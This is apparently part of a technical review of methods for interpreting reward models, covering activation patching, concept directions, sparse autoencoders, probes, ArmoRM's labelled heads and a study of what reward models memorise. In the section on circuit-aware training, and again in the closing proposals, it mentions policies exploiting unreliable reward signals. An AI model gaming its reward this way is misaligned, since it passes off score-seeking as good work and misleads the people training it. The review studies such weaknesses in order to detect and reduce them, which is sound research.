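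### Following the gap through the layers

Nadaf's reward lens adds up the contributions layer by layer to give a running score gap. It is named after the logit lens, which does the same for next-token predictions. The summary statistic is the depth, as a fraction of the network's total depth, at which the running gap first reaches half its final value.

If a network's four layers contribute 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 to the gap, the running gap after each layer is 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, so it first reaches half its final value at the last layer. The table gives the average depth at which this happens and the average size of the final gap, in each model's own reward units.

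| Pairs | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final gap | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half the gap typically appears only around the 29th of the 32 layers. ArmoRM reaches the halfway point earlier and much less consistently, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for Skywork. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM computing 19 separate scores and weighting them differently for each prompt.

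The differences in depth may also come from the statistic itself, which tends to come out early and erratic when the final gap is small. If the last layer in the example had contributed −0.2 instead of 1.6, the final gap would have been 0.2, and the first layer would already have passed half of it. ArmoRM's results fit this pattern, with the depth coming earlier as the average gap gets smaller across all four rows. Four rows aren't many, but repeating the analysis only on pairs with large gaps would be an easy test. The library also calculates ArmoRM's gaps from the average of its 19 weight vectors and ignores the weighting by prompt, so they aren't gaps in its actual score.

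The Skywork result is more solid, but the reward lens only picks up information that already lies along w. A middle layer could detect an error in a response and encode it in another direction, and the last few layers could then rotate it towards w. To find out when the network first distinguishes the two responses, a developer would have to fit a separate linear probe at each layer.

The attribution results have a similar limitation. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every combination of model and category that Nadaf lists. In Skywork, the top three were nearly always MLPs from the last four layers. But if the last layers add longer vectors than other layers do, those vectors will have large projections onto almost any direction. Ranking the components again with a random vector in place of w would show how much of the last layers' dominance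 is specific to the reward.

### Testing the candidates by activation patching

Attribution describes what each component added to the score. Researchers use activation patching to test whether the score depends on a component. They run the network on the chosen response, replace one component's output with its output on the rejected response, let the rest of the network run, and record how far the score falls. The reverse swap, which puts the component's output on the chosen response into a run on the rejected one, tests whether that component alone can raise the score.

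A component's contribution and its causal effect can differ even when both are measured correctly. Suppose an early sublayer A detects an arithmetic error and records it at right angles to w, and a later MLP, B, responds by lowering the score by 2. Attribution gives A a contribution of 0 and B a contribution of −2, but patching A changes the score by 2 because B no longer receives the information. A component's effect can also be smaller than its contribution. If a later layer C lowers the score by 1.5 whenever B does not lower it, patching B changes the score by only 0.5.

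Nadaf patched all 64 sublayers for only one pair each from helpfulness, correctness and safety, perhaps because each pair took about half an hour. For each pair, he ranked the sublayers by the size of their attribution and by the size of their patching effect, then correlated the two rankings. For Skywork, the correlation was −0.445 for the helpfulness pair, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, a mean of −0.256. For ArmoRM, the correlations were −0.282, +0.125 and +0.075, a mean of −0.027. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the MLPs of layers 31, 30 and 29 had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. The MLPs of layers 0 and 1 and the attention sublayer of layer 0 had the largest patching effects (30.31, 11.53 and 6.09).

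Nadaf's main conclusion is that attribution doesn't predict causal importance. He explains the weak effects of the late MLPs by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for whatever a patch removes.

Compensation by later layers can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the reward head come after it. Apart from the effect of the rescaling, swapping the MLP's output at the last token has to change the score by the MLP's contribution to the gap. An attribution of 5.60 with a patching effect near zero therefore points to a problem with the patching.

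The likely cause is the way the library aligns two responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the chosen response is longer, the library never patches its last token, so patching the last MLP has no effect. If the chosen response is shorter, its last token gets the activation of a token in the middle of the rejected response.

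Position-by-position copying could also explain the large effects of the first layers. Attribution covers only the last token, but a patch changes every position it reaches. The output of layer 0 mostly encodes which words are present, so replacing it across the sequence gives later layers a mixture of two texts. Cleanly replacing all the activations would lower the score only to that of the rejected response, a drop equal to the gap between the two responses' scores. That gap averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs, yet a single patch lowered the score by 30. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) warns that patches can give misleading results when they take a network outside its normal range of activations, which appears to have happened here.

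The library includes a check for such patches, but its default threshold seems too low. The check flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance from the average activation, which is a distance in units of the typical spread, is above 2. If activations were normally distributed in a space of 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary one would lie about 64 units from the average (the square root of 4,096), so the check would flag nearly all of them.

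The warning against treating attribution as causal evidence is sound, but the general argument supports it better than these correlations do. The reported p-values (0.0002 for Skywork's helpfulness pair) are calculated as if the 64 components of one pair were independent observations, and they provide no evidence about other pairs. We don't know how well attribution would predict patching effects in a properly aligned experiment.

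Such an experiment would use pairs with the same number of tokens that differ in only one or two of them. The PyPI page for the *reward-lens* package demonstrates it with a suitable pair, "2+2 equals 4." and "2+2 equals 5." The last MLP's two measurements have to agree, so comparing them also tests the code. To cover hundreds of pairs, a developer could start with attribution patching, which *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes as an efficient gradient-based approximation, and then use full patching only for the leading candidates.

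The library's bias probes are even weaker evidence than the correlations. They use one to three pairs per bias, and the reported effect size for repetition is infinite because that probe has only one pair.

### Concept directions and the straight-line result

Another method starts from a concept, such as confidence or formality, and compares its direction with w. For each of six traits, Nadaf averaged the differences between the hidden states of responses with and without the trait, then scaled the result to unit length to get a concept vector v. Its alignment is the cosine of the angle between v and w. To measure the concept's causal effect, he added multiples of v to the hidden state, from −2v to 2v, and recorded the change in the score per unit of v. The last column of the table shows this slope divided by the alignment.

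| Concept (Skywork) | Alignment with w | Slope | Slope ÷ alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The score changed along almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the network represents the concepts as linear directions. But the appendix explains that the library adds the vector at a layer of the user's choice, and that the default is the last one. If the table comes from the default setting, the straight lines follow from the design of the head. Adding αv to the final hidden state changes the score by

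w·(h + αv) − w·h = α · ‖w‖ · (alignment)

This is a straight line in α for any vector, and dividing its slope by the alignment always gives the same constant, ‖w‖. If the library adds the vector before the final rescaling, the rescaling would change the constant and bend the lines a little. The ratios in the table vary by less than 5%, as we would expect from an addition at the last layer. The slopes therefore contain almost no information beyond the alignments. A random vector with an alignment of 0.340 would have given about the same slope as the agreement vector.

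A real test would add the vector at a middle layer, where the rest of the network has to process it, and compare the result with random vectors of the same length. (ArmoRM's ratios vary from 0.05 to 0.10, probably because its actual score depends on the weighting by prompt and the alignments don't.)

The confidence and hedging vectors have alignments of 0.261 and 0.245, although the traits are opposites. If the vectors captured only these traits, one alignment should be positive and the other negative. Both values are far larger than chance would explain, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Most likely, all six vectors share a component that has little to do with the named traits. For instance, the examples that display a trait may be fuller or better written than those that don't. Subtracting the hedging vector from the confidence vector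 cancels whatever they share, and the difference has a dot product of only 0.016 with w's unit vector. Unless the two vectors are nearly identical, this means that Skywork's head hardly distinguishes confidence from hedging along this direction.

A list of named concepts may also be incomplete. *Probing Preference Representations* is relevant to this problem.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measured how far responses lay from the centres of several preference dimensions in a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Some responses were far from every centre, so these dimensions may not explain the scores the model gave them.

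### Removing a direction from the head

Concept directions become more informative when researchers remove them and test the model on new data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. Their contrasts were tighter than Nadaf's. For uncertainty, both responses gave the same answer to the same question, and one of them began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The average difference between the hidden states, scaled to unit length, gives a direction p. Before the head computes the score, the method subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along p. Because the head is linear, this is the same as editing w:

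w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

Here too, the algebra guarantees that the score stops responding to p, but not that the model will judge new responses better. Fein and colleagues tested whether it does. Before the edit, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained the uncertain phrase. The edit reduced this penalty in all five models and left their mean accuracy on RewardBench2 at 70.1%. Similar edits reduced biases related to length and to the position of an answer, but not the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user.

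The effect of the edit depends on its strength. Fein and colleagues also tested whether each model preferred high stated confidence for correct answers and low stated confidence for wrong ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In its sister model built on Llama, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. In the second model, the directions evidently carried useful information as well as bias.

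In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of edit but found the directions differently. They collected pairs in which a reward model preferred a flawed response to a good one, averaged the shift in hidden state for each type of flaw, and removed the three or four worst directions together. On unseen pairs with the same types of flaw, accuracy rose by 15 to 36 percentage points across eight reward models. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 65.9% to 84.4%, while accuracy on other types of flaw fell from 91.2% to 89.6%.

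GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed responses for the targeted categories by altering good ones, so the directions may partly capture traces of its rewriting. They must also capture something else, because seven of the eight models also improved on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate test. Liu and colleagues often had to subtract more than the full component, up to 2.5 times as much for one model. Subtracting more than the full component reverses its sign, so the edited model penalises the direction.

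These edits subtract a suspect concept from w, which Nadaf only proposes. They show that some faults are easy to reduce by editing the head, but they don't identify which layers produced those faults. Neither group trained a policy with reinforcement learning against an edited model, although Fein and colleagues tested the length edit in best-of-n sampling. With 64 candidates per mathematics problem, the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

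### Causal studies of neurons and layers

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the signal in individual neurons. They trained 54 small reward models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on preference data for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. In each model, they set to zero the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one objective and often suppress the other.

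The detailed results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the intervention made the models' scores noisier. On XSTest, which checks for excessive refusals, the harmlessness models chose correctly in 98.7% of the pairs that called for a refusal and 5.8% of those that called for an answer. After the intervention, the figures were 71.2% and 32.8%. Both moved towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Any damage that adds noise to the scores would raise accuracy on tests where a model had almost always been wrong, so the gains don't show that these neurons suppress the opposite objective.

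Their experiments on shared neurons are more informative. About half of the neurons selected for either objective were selected for both, compared with 30% expected by chance. In models trained on both objectives, zeroing the shared neurons lowered harmlessness scores by 10 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4, while zeroing those specific to one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2. The shared group is about twice as large as each of the others, but size alone hardly explains an eightfold difference.

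Tanwar and Atanasova then patched activations from the single-objective models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tests, activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models tended to push accuracy in opposite directions when patched into the shared neurons. This pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tests. This kind of patching runs two models on the same text, so it avoids the alignment problem in Nadaf's experiment. However, the study doesn't replicate his results, because its models are much smaller and it doesn't compare attribution with patching.

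Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, also patched hidden states between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with both running on the same text. Using 80 preference pairs, he measured how replacing one layer's hidden states changed the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16.

This is closer to an implicit reward model than to one with a scalar head, and it doesn't contradict the late appearance of the gap in Skywork. Middle layers could distinguish the responses, and late layers could align the result with the output. Chaudhury also reports a regression in which only layer 8 has a non-zero coefficient. That coefficient is negative, so larger changes at layer 8 went with smaller gains, which fits poorly with his claim that the layer carries the improvement.

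### Using circuits to guide training

A circuit is a group of components that together perform a function. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes finding the circuits that handle rare kinds of preference and strengthening them during training. Liu hypothesises that these circuits get few training examples and so give unreliable scores, which a policy can exploit. The method would look for neurons that are more active on rare inputs, group those that fire together, and confirm their role by patching. Each circuit would then get a vulnerability score based on how consistent its activity is, how strongly small changes to it affect the reward, and how many of the rare inputs activate it. Developers would use the vulnerability scores to generate extra training data, add penalties to the loss or combine several models.

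This position paper has no experiments, and parts of the design need work. One penalty lowers the variance of a circuit's activity across rare inputs. A circuit with the same activity on every rare input would minimise that penalty, but it could no longer tell good rare responses from bad ones. The proposed loss for the extra data also needs a target score for each response, but preference pairs only determine differences between scores.

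Nadaf's plans, also untested, include tracking the reward lens during training and studying how the results change with model size. He also proposes leaving one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, predicting from that gap in coverage that a policy will exploit it, and then training a policy to test the prediction.

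## Identifying the features that carry the score

A developer who knows exactly which layers produce the score still has to find out what those layers respond to, which might be correct arithmetic, a confident tone or a polite closing line. Some researchers break the hidden state into many small features and name them afterwards. Others choose an attribute first, such as harmlessness, and look for it in the hidden state.

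### Writing the score as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a hidden state h as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of activities z_1, …, z_M, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state as

ĥ = c + z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 + … + z_M f_M

where each feature f_i is a direction in the hidden space and c is a constant vector. The dictionary often has 8 or 16 times as many features as h has coordinates. Training minimises the distance between h and ĥ but lets only a few features be active at once. The hope is that each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, which is rarely true of a single neuron.

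Because the reward is linear in the final hidden state, it splits in the same way:

r = Σ z_i (w·f_i) + w·(h − ĥ) + constant

Each feature contributes to the score its activity times its alignment with the reward direction (the dot product w·f_i, not the cosine). Suppose three features are active, with activities of 3.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and alignments of +0.4, −0.8 and +0.3. Their contributions are 1.2, −1.2 and 0.6, so the score is 0.6, ignoring the constant. Deleting the third feature brings the score to 0. The second feature is the least active, but its strong negative alignment cancels the contribution of the most active one, so a list of the most active features would explain this score badly.

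The example assumes that the autoencoder rebuilds h exactly. If the reconstruction error contributes another 0.5 along w, the true score is 1.1, and the named features account for little more than half of it. Training keeps the total error across all directions small, but w is only one of thousands. An autoencoder can reproduce a hidden state well and still miss much of the score, so it's worth checking the error term before trusting the list of features.

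As with the concept directions in the previous section, deleting a feature from the final hidden state necessarily changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. The feature's name is uncertain, however. Another language model usually supplies it by reading the passages that activate the feature and describing what they have in common.

### Features that differ between chosen and rejected responses

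An early application to reward models came from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*. They trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. Then they fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, to hidden states three quarters of the way through the network. For each feature, they added up its activity over all chosen responses (A₊) and all rejected responses (A₋) and computed

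s = (A₊ − A₋) / (A₊ + A₋ + C)

where C is the average of A₊ + A₋ over all features. C keeps rare features from getting extreme values. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets 0.4, but one with totals of 3 and 1 gets only 0.02.

GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety on a 5-point scale, and 32 of them got the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points.

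GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but the feature is more active on chosen responses than on rejected ones (s = +0.59). Perhaps it responds to any mention of harmful material, including mentions in refusals. A developer who relied on the description and penalised the feature could make the reward model less safe.

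The ranking also leaves out the reward direction. A large s means a feature correlates with the annotators' choices, but later layers may not use it. However, Shi and colleagues showed that altering training pairs selected with these features changed the safety accuracy of retrained models and hardly affected their chat accuracy, so the features track something the models learn from the data.

*SparseRM* (2025) trains a reward head on a selected set of features, so the score is computed from them. One of its test cases is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular falsehoods. For this case, it classes four of the ten most prominent features in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b-it as directly related to judging correctness. Their descriptions include "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". A feature that detects joking may well help on questions whose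 wrong answers sound like jokes, but it would not help detect falsehoods stated in a serious tone.

### A reward model with an autoencoder inside

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the autoencoder part of the reward model itself in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, published at AAAI 2026. To build this model, called SARM, they first trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using 50 million sequences of web text. They used only the hidden state at each sentence's last token because they wanted features of whole sentences, not single words.

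Next, they discarded the decoder and every layer above the middle one, and attached a linear head directly to the activities:

r = Σ z_i v_i

where v_i is the weight of feature i. They trained the head and the remaining layers with the Bradley-Terry loss on 80,000 of Skywork's preference pairs, keeping the encoder fixed. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, and at most 192 can be active at once. Every score is therefore an exact sum of up to 192 terms, with no reconstruction error, though 192 terms are still a lot to read.

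The table gives four of the features, with GPT-4o's names for them and an example of the text that activates each one.

| Name | Weight | A passage that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | Advice on reusable, modular code |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
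| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Instructions for deleting the logs of a hack |

The features have the signs one would hope for, but their names leave out some details. The passage in the second row is a stock closing line unrelated to ethics, so that feature may be rewarding polite sign-offs. The first feature rewards mathematics as a subject. On a mathematics prompt, both responses will usually activate it and most of its effect will cancel, but on other prompts it could favour a response that adds unnecessary calculations. The decomposition doesn't prove that either fault exists, but a developer can use it to decide what to test.

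### Accuracy and steering in SARM

The larger SARM, which has 4.3 billion parameters after the cut, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. The conventional 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 71.8 and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. About 70% of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from Ties, one of the six categories, where it scored 79.6 against Skywork's 71.7. Ties covers questions with several equally good answers. SARM scored lower than Skywork on Safety, at 91.3 against 94.2.

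Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. That may be right, but their comparison doesn't include an ordinary linear head on the same halved network, which would separate the effect of the autoencoder from the effects of halving the network and of the training schedule. Two smaller versions, built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama, scored 62.5 and 64.2, below all the conventional open models in the comparison. Those models are all much larger, so these scores don't show whether the autoencoder reduces accuracy at the smaller size.

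When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell from 73.6 to 68.4. With an encoder pretrained on individual tokens instead of sentence endings, it was 71.5. Pretraining clearly helps, but the random encoder's score also shows that good accuracy is weak evidence for meaningful features, presumably because the layers below can adapt to almost any encoder. They adapt in the full SARM too, so a feature's meaning may drift during reward training. Zhang and colleagues named the features after that training, so the names at least describe the finished model.

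They also tested whether changing one weight could steer the scores. They took the feature that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RM-Bench's safety pairs, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the RewardBench 2 responses. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while those of all other responses barely changed. This is again partly arithmetic, because changing the weight can't affect a response on which the feature is inactive. But the result also shows that the feature was selective for good responses to safety prompts on a test set that wasn't used to choose it.

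However, the "other" group combines bad answers to safety prompts with all responses from the other five categories, so a rise in the bad safety answers' scores could go unnoticed. Such a rise would matter because raising the scores of both responses in a pair by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. Accuracy on the safety pairs before and after the change would be a better measure than a shift in the distribution of scores.

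### Probing for named attributes

To build a linear probe, the developer chooses an attribute, freezes the reward model, collects responses labelled for that attribute, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the label from the final hidden state. *Probing Preference Representations* uses such probes in a benchmark, MRMBench, which covers six attributes: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe uses roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses for training and about 1,000 for testing. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per attribute and a hard version with three.

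The best reward model in the published table, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. No model scored highest on every attribute. The paper concludes that reward models capture human preferences well but have difficulty capturing all six attributes at once.

Some of these accuracies mean less than they seem to. Probes on five reward models with different backbones have exactly the same accuracy on the easy complexity task, 90.9%. In that task's training data, 87% of responses are labelled "basic", so a probe that always answers "basic" would do about as well. On the hard coherence task, probes on two models scored about 21%, worse than random guessing among three labels. This could happen if a probe always gave the same uncommon label. Calculating the accuracy for each label separately and then averaging would reveal such probes.

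The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because its five "baselines" are language models that the researchers had trained as reward models on public preference data. Without probes on the original language models, we can't tell how much of the information was there before reward training.

MRMBench's main practical claim is that a reward model's probe accuracy predicts the quality of a policy trained against it. The researchers trained ten reward models, using two Llama backbones and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and then trained a policy against each with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each of the six attributes, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8.

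More data and a larger backbone could improve both the probes and the policies without either causing the other. But they should also raise ordinary accuracy on preference pairs, which predicted the policies' overall win rates less well. The correlation was 0.34 for RewardBench and 0.78 for RM-Bench, compared with 0.89 for MRMBench. With ten models, the difference between 0.78 and 0.89 could easily be chance. The probes may be useful for choosing between reward models from one family, but it's unclear whether the result holds for models with different training recipes.

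### Encoded information and used information

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains some information, but not that the score depends on it. For example, a probe might predict formality perfectly from a direction at right angles to w, but the reward head ignores that direction.

A probe on the final hidden state can also miss information that decided the score. For example, an early layer might detect that a request is dangerous, and a later layer might then move refusals further along w without preserving the danger signal. The distinction between what a probe can find and what decides the score matters much less for a safety filter, which only has to detect harmful content.

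A probe's direction can also pick up attributes other than the one it was trained to detect. If formal responses in the labelled data are usually correct, a formality probe will partly detect correctness, and its direction may line up with w for that reason alone. To test whether the reward model uses formality, a developer can rewrite responses to change their formality and little else, then compare the scores. Activation patching, with the precautions from the previous section, can then help find the components responsible.

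Inference-time probing, the method in *Probing Preference Representations*, has the same problem. It sorts labelled responses by attribute and label, averages the hidden states in each group, and measures how far a new response lies from each average. The paper takes a short distance to mean that the reward relies on that attribute. But distance counts every direction equally, while the reward depends only on the position along w. A response about bombs may lie close to the harmlessness averages because of its topic, even if its score depends on something else.

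The distance seems more useful as a warning sign. During policy training, the researchers discarded any sample whose distance to the nearest average was above 140. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's responses in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. These win rates come from a single random seed.

The most likely explanation is that distant responses are unlike the labelled data, so their scores are more likely to be unreliable. If so, the six attributes may not matter. The filter would discard a response 150 units from the nearest average, at right angles to w, even though it has the same reward as that average. Measuring the distance to a single average of all the labelled responses instead would show whether dividing them into attributes helps.

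### Heads with labels

Developers can guarantee that the score uses the named attributes by computing it from them. ArmoRM, one of the two models that Nadaf analysed, works this way. To build it, Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the backbone of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted 19 linear heads to ratings from eight datasets (2024: *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). Each head is in effect a linear probe for one kind of rating.

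Most of the heads gave higher scores to long responses, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score. They chose the multiples so that the corrected scores no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. A small gating network then uses the prompt to assign non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone.

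The gating weights are fixed for any given prompt, so the reward splits exactly into 19 labelled contributions. The researchers hoped this breakdown would expose faults, for instance by showing that 60% of a high score came from length. That works only if the labels describe what the heads do in practice, and one of the researchers' own examples is discouraging. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the model's documentation page by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, lists the largest coefficients for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following.

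The prompt has nothing to do with code. The gating network evidently learned to use the code-complexity head to help rank ordinary responses, perhaps because the head also measures some general kind of elaborateness. The head affects the score, but how it does so isn't clear from its label.

### Testing the labels

An informal audit posted on an online forum tested the 19 heads one at a time. Its results need some caution because the forum rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models, and no independent group seems to have repeated the measurements. The auditor counted a head as valid if it scored the chosen response higher in at least 65% of pairs, with a positive and statistically significant difference. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Seventeen passed on RewardBench, and the auditor counted 18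 on HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of each response.

At least four of the 19 heads predicted human judgement above chance in the first result, although the post reports only one. With 800 pairs, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the heads that scored 61%, 60% and 57% were also clearly above chance. Others were clearly below it. The table gives the accuracy of the five heads for which HelpSteer2 has matching ratings. The last column uses pairs that differ by at least 2 points on the head's attribute and by at most 1 point on the other four.

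| Head | Anthropic's pairs | HelpSteer2, general pairs | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

Four of the five figures for general pairs on HelpSteer2 are below 65%, so the auditor must have used a looser standard for the count of 18 than for the count of one. That explains part of the contrast, but accuracy also differs between the datasets by about 20 percentage points for most of these heads.

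For verbosity and complexity, the test data explain the difference well. A verbosity head should give the longer response a higher score whether or not annotators liked it. If they usually chose the shorter response, a working verbosity head would be right less than half the time, and its 95% on targeted pairs suggests that it does measure length. (The figure for complexity comes from only 35 targeted pairs.)

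Something similar may have happened with helpfulness. When annotators choose the less harmful of two responses, the one they reject is often more helpful. The auditor took the first 800 pairs of a file that combines the helpfulness and harmlessness data. If the file lists the harmlessness comparisons first, the sample may have contained hardly any pairs in which annotators chose based on helpfulness.

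That can't explain why the head the auditor called "safety" scored only 52% on the same pairs. It may not have been the safety head. The auditor's names include "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which are among the 19 on ArmoRM's documentation page, so the auditor may have mislabelled some heads. The names of the five heads in the table are more trustworthy, because the verbosity and complexity heads respond strongly to the matching ratings. But those five heads were trained on ratings from the original HelpSteer dataset, so HelpSteer2 is a less independent test than the auditor claims.

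Even correctly labelled heads may not measure separate things. The auditor found a correlation of 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness scores, although the heads' weight vectors are nearly at right angles on average. Both can be true because the scores also depend on the hidden state. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their scores rise and fall together if the two coordinates of the hidden state do. The gating network could then move weight from helpfulness to correctness with little effect on the reward, so the share that ArmoRM attributes to either one is partly arbitrary.

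Running ArmoRM's combined score on the same 800 pairs would help separate the remaining explanations. If the combined score also did badly, the pairs or their formatting would be the likely cause. If it did well, the heads would contain useful information that the auditor's test of one head at a time missed, and the next step would be to repeat that test with the official names.

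## Testing for shortcuts and inherited values

A reward model gets its preferences from the preference pairs it is trained on and the language model it starts from. Both can supply preferences that have little to do with quality. A developer can test for these by changing the training data or the starting model and recording how the scores change, without examining the network's internals.

### Counterfactual memorisation

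Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained many reward models on overlapping subsets of the same data. For each preference pair, they compared the models that had trained on it with the models that hadn't. The difference is the pair's counterfactual memorisation:

M = (mean P over models trained on the pair) − (mean P over the other models)

Here P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability that a model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the two means are 0.95 and 0.40, M is 0.55, and the models needed to see the pair to get it right. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, M is 0.02, because the models learned enough from the other pairs. Means of 0.45 and 0.43 also give 0.02, so we need the means to interpret M.

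The data came from two collections of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM has 57,900 pairs of responses from about 1,400 users, who rated each response from 1 to 100. COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs from users in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses. For each collection, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on top of Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets. They left out whole users at a time, so that a model couldn't learn a user's preference on a left-out pair from that user's other choices.

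Part of M may therefore reflect a user's general tastes rather than the individual pair. The effect is probably small, because M varied much more within users than between them. A bigger problem is that the second mean is noisy, because it comes from only five models per pair.

The training schedule also encouraged memorisation. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one pass over the data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY, but Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes, which lowered it to 63% and 69%. Developers usually stop after one pass, so their reward models probably memorise less. However, the researchers trained only added parameters, about 2% of the total, which usually reduces memorisation. They also ran a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, and its memorisation values correlated strongly with those of the smaller backbone.

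### What the reward models memorised

The models ranked most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them. To explain the differences between pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by features such as length, politeness and refusal, and by facts about the user and the source of the responses. They trained a small network to predict the two means and M from these features, and split each prediction into each feature's contribution. The features explained 39% of the variance in M for PRISM and about a third for COMMUNITY. These are associations, because the researchers didn't edit any responses to test whether the features caused the differences.

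Training on a pair helped most when the user had a strong preference. As the difference between a user's two ratings grew, P rose steadily for models trained on the pair but hardly changed for the others, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model should handle obvious cases by general rules and memorise only difficult ones.

For PRISM, the pattern may come from the training loss, which included a margin based on the users' ratings. That margin would normally make P rise with the rating difference on training pairs, whatever the network memorised. COMMUNITY shows the same pattern without a margin in the loss, but the researchers had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered. The pairs with strong preferences also may not have been easy for the models, since P didn't rise with the strength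 of preference on unseen pairs. A user can feel strongly about a matter of taste that the models can't predict from other users' choices.

**Response-model identity.** In PRISM, the responses to a user's first message came from a pool of 21 language models. The strongest predictor of memorisation was which model had written each response. The reward models' average score for each language model closely followed the users' own average ratings (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.81 to 0.85). Scoring a response by which model wrote it usually works, because better language models write better responses. This shortcut fails when a user prefers a response from a weaker model. The reward models did much worse on such pairs when they hadn't seen them, but only moderately worse when they had.

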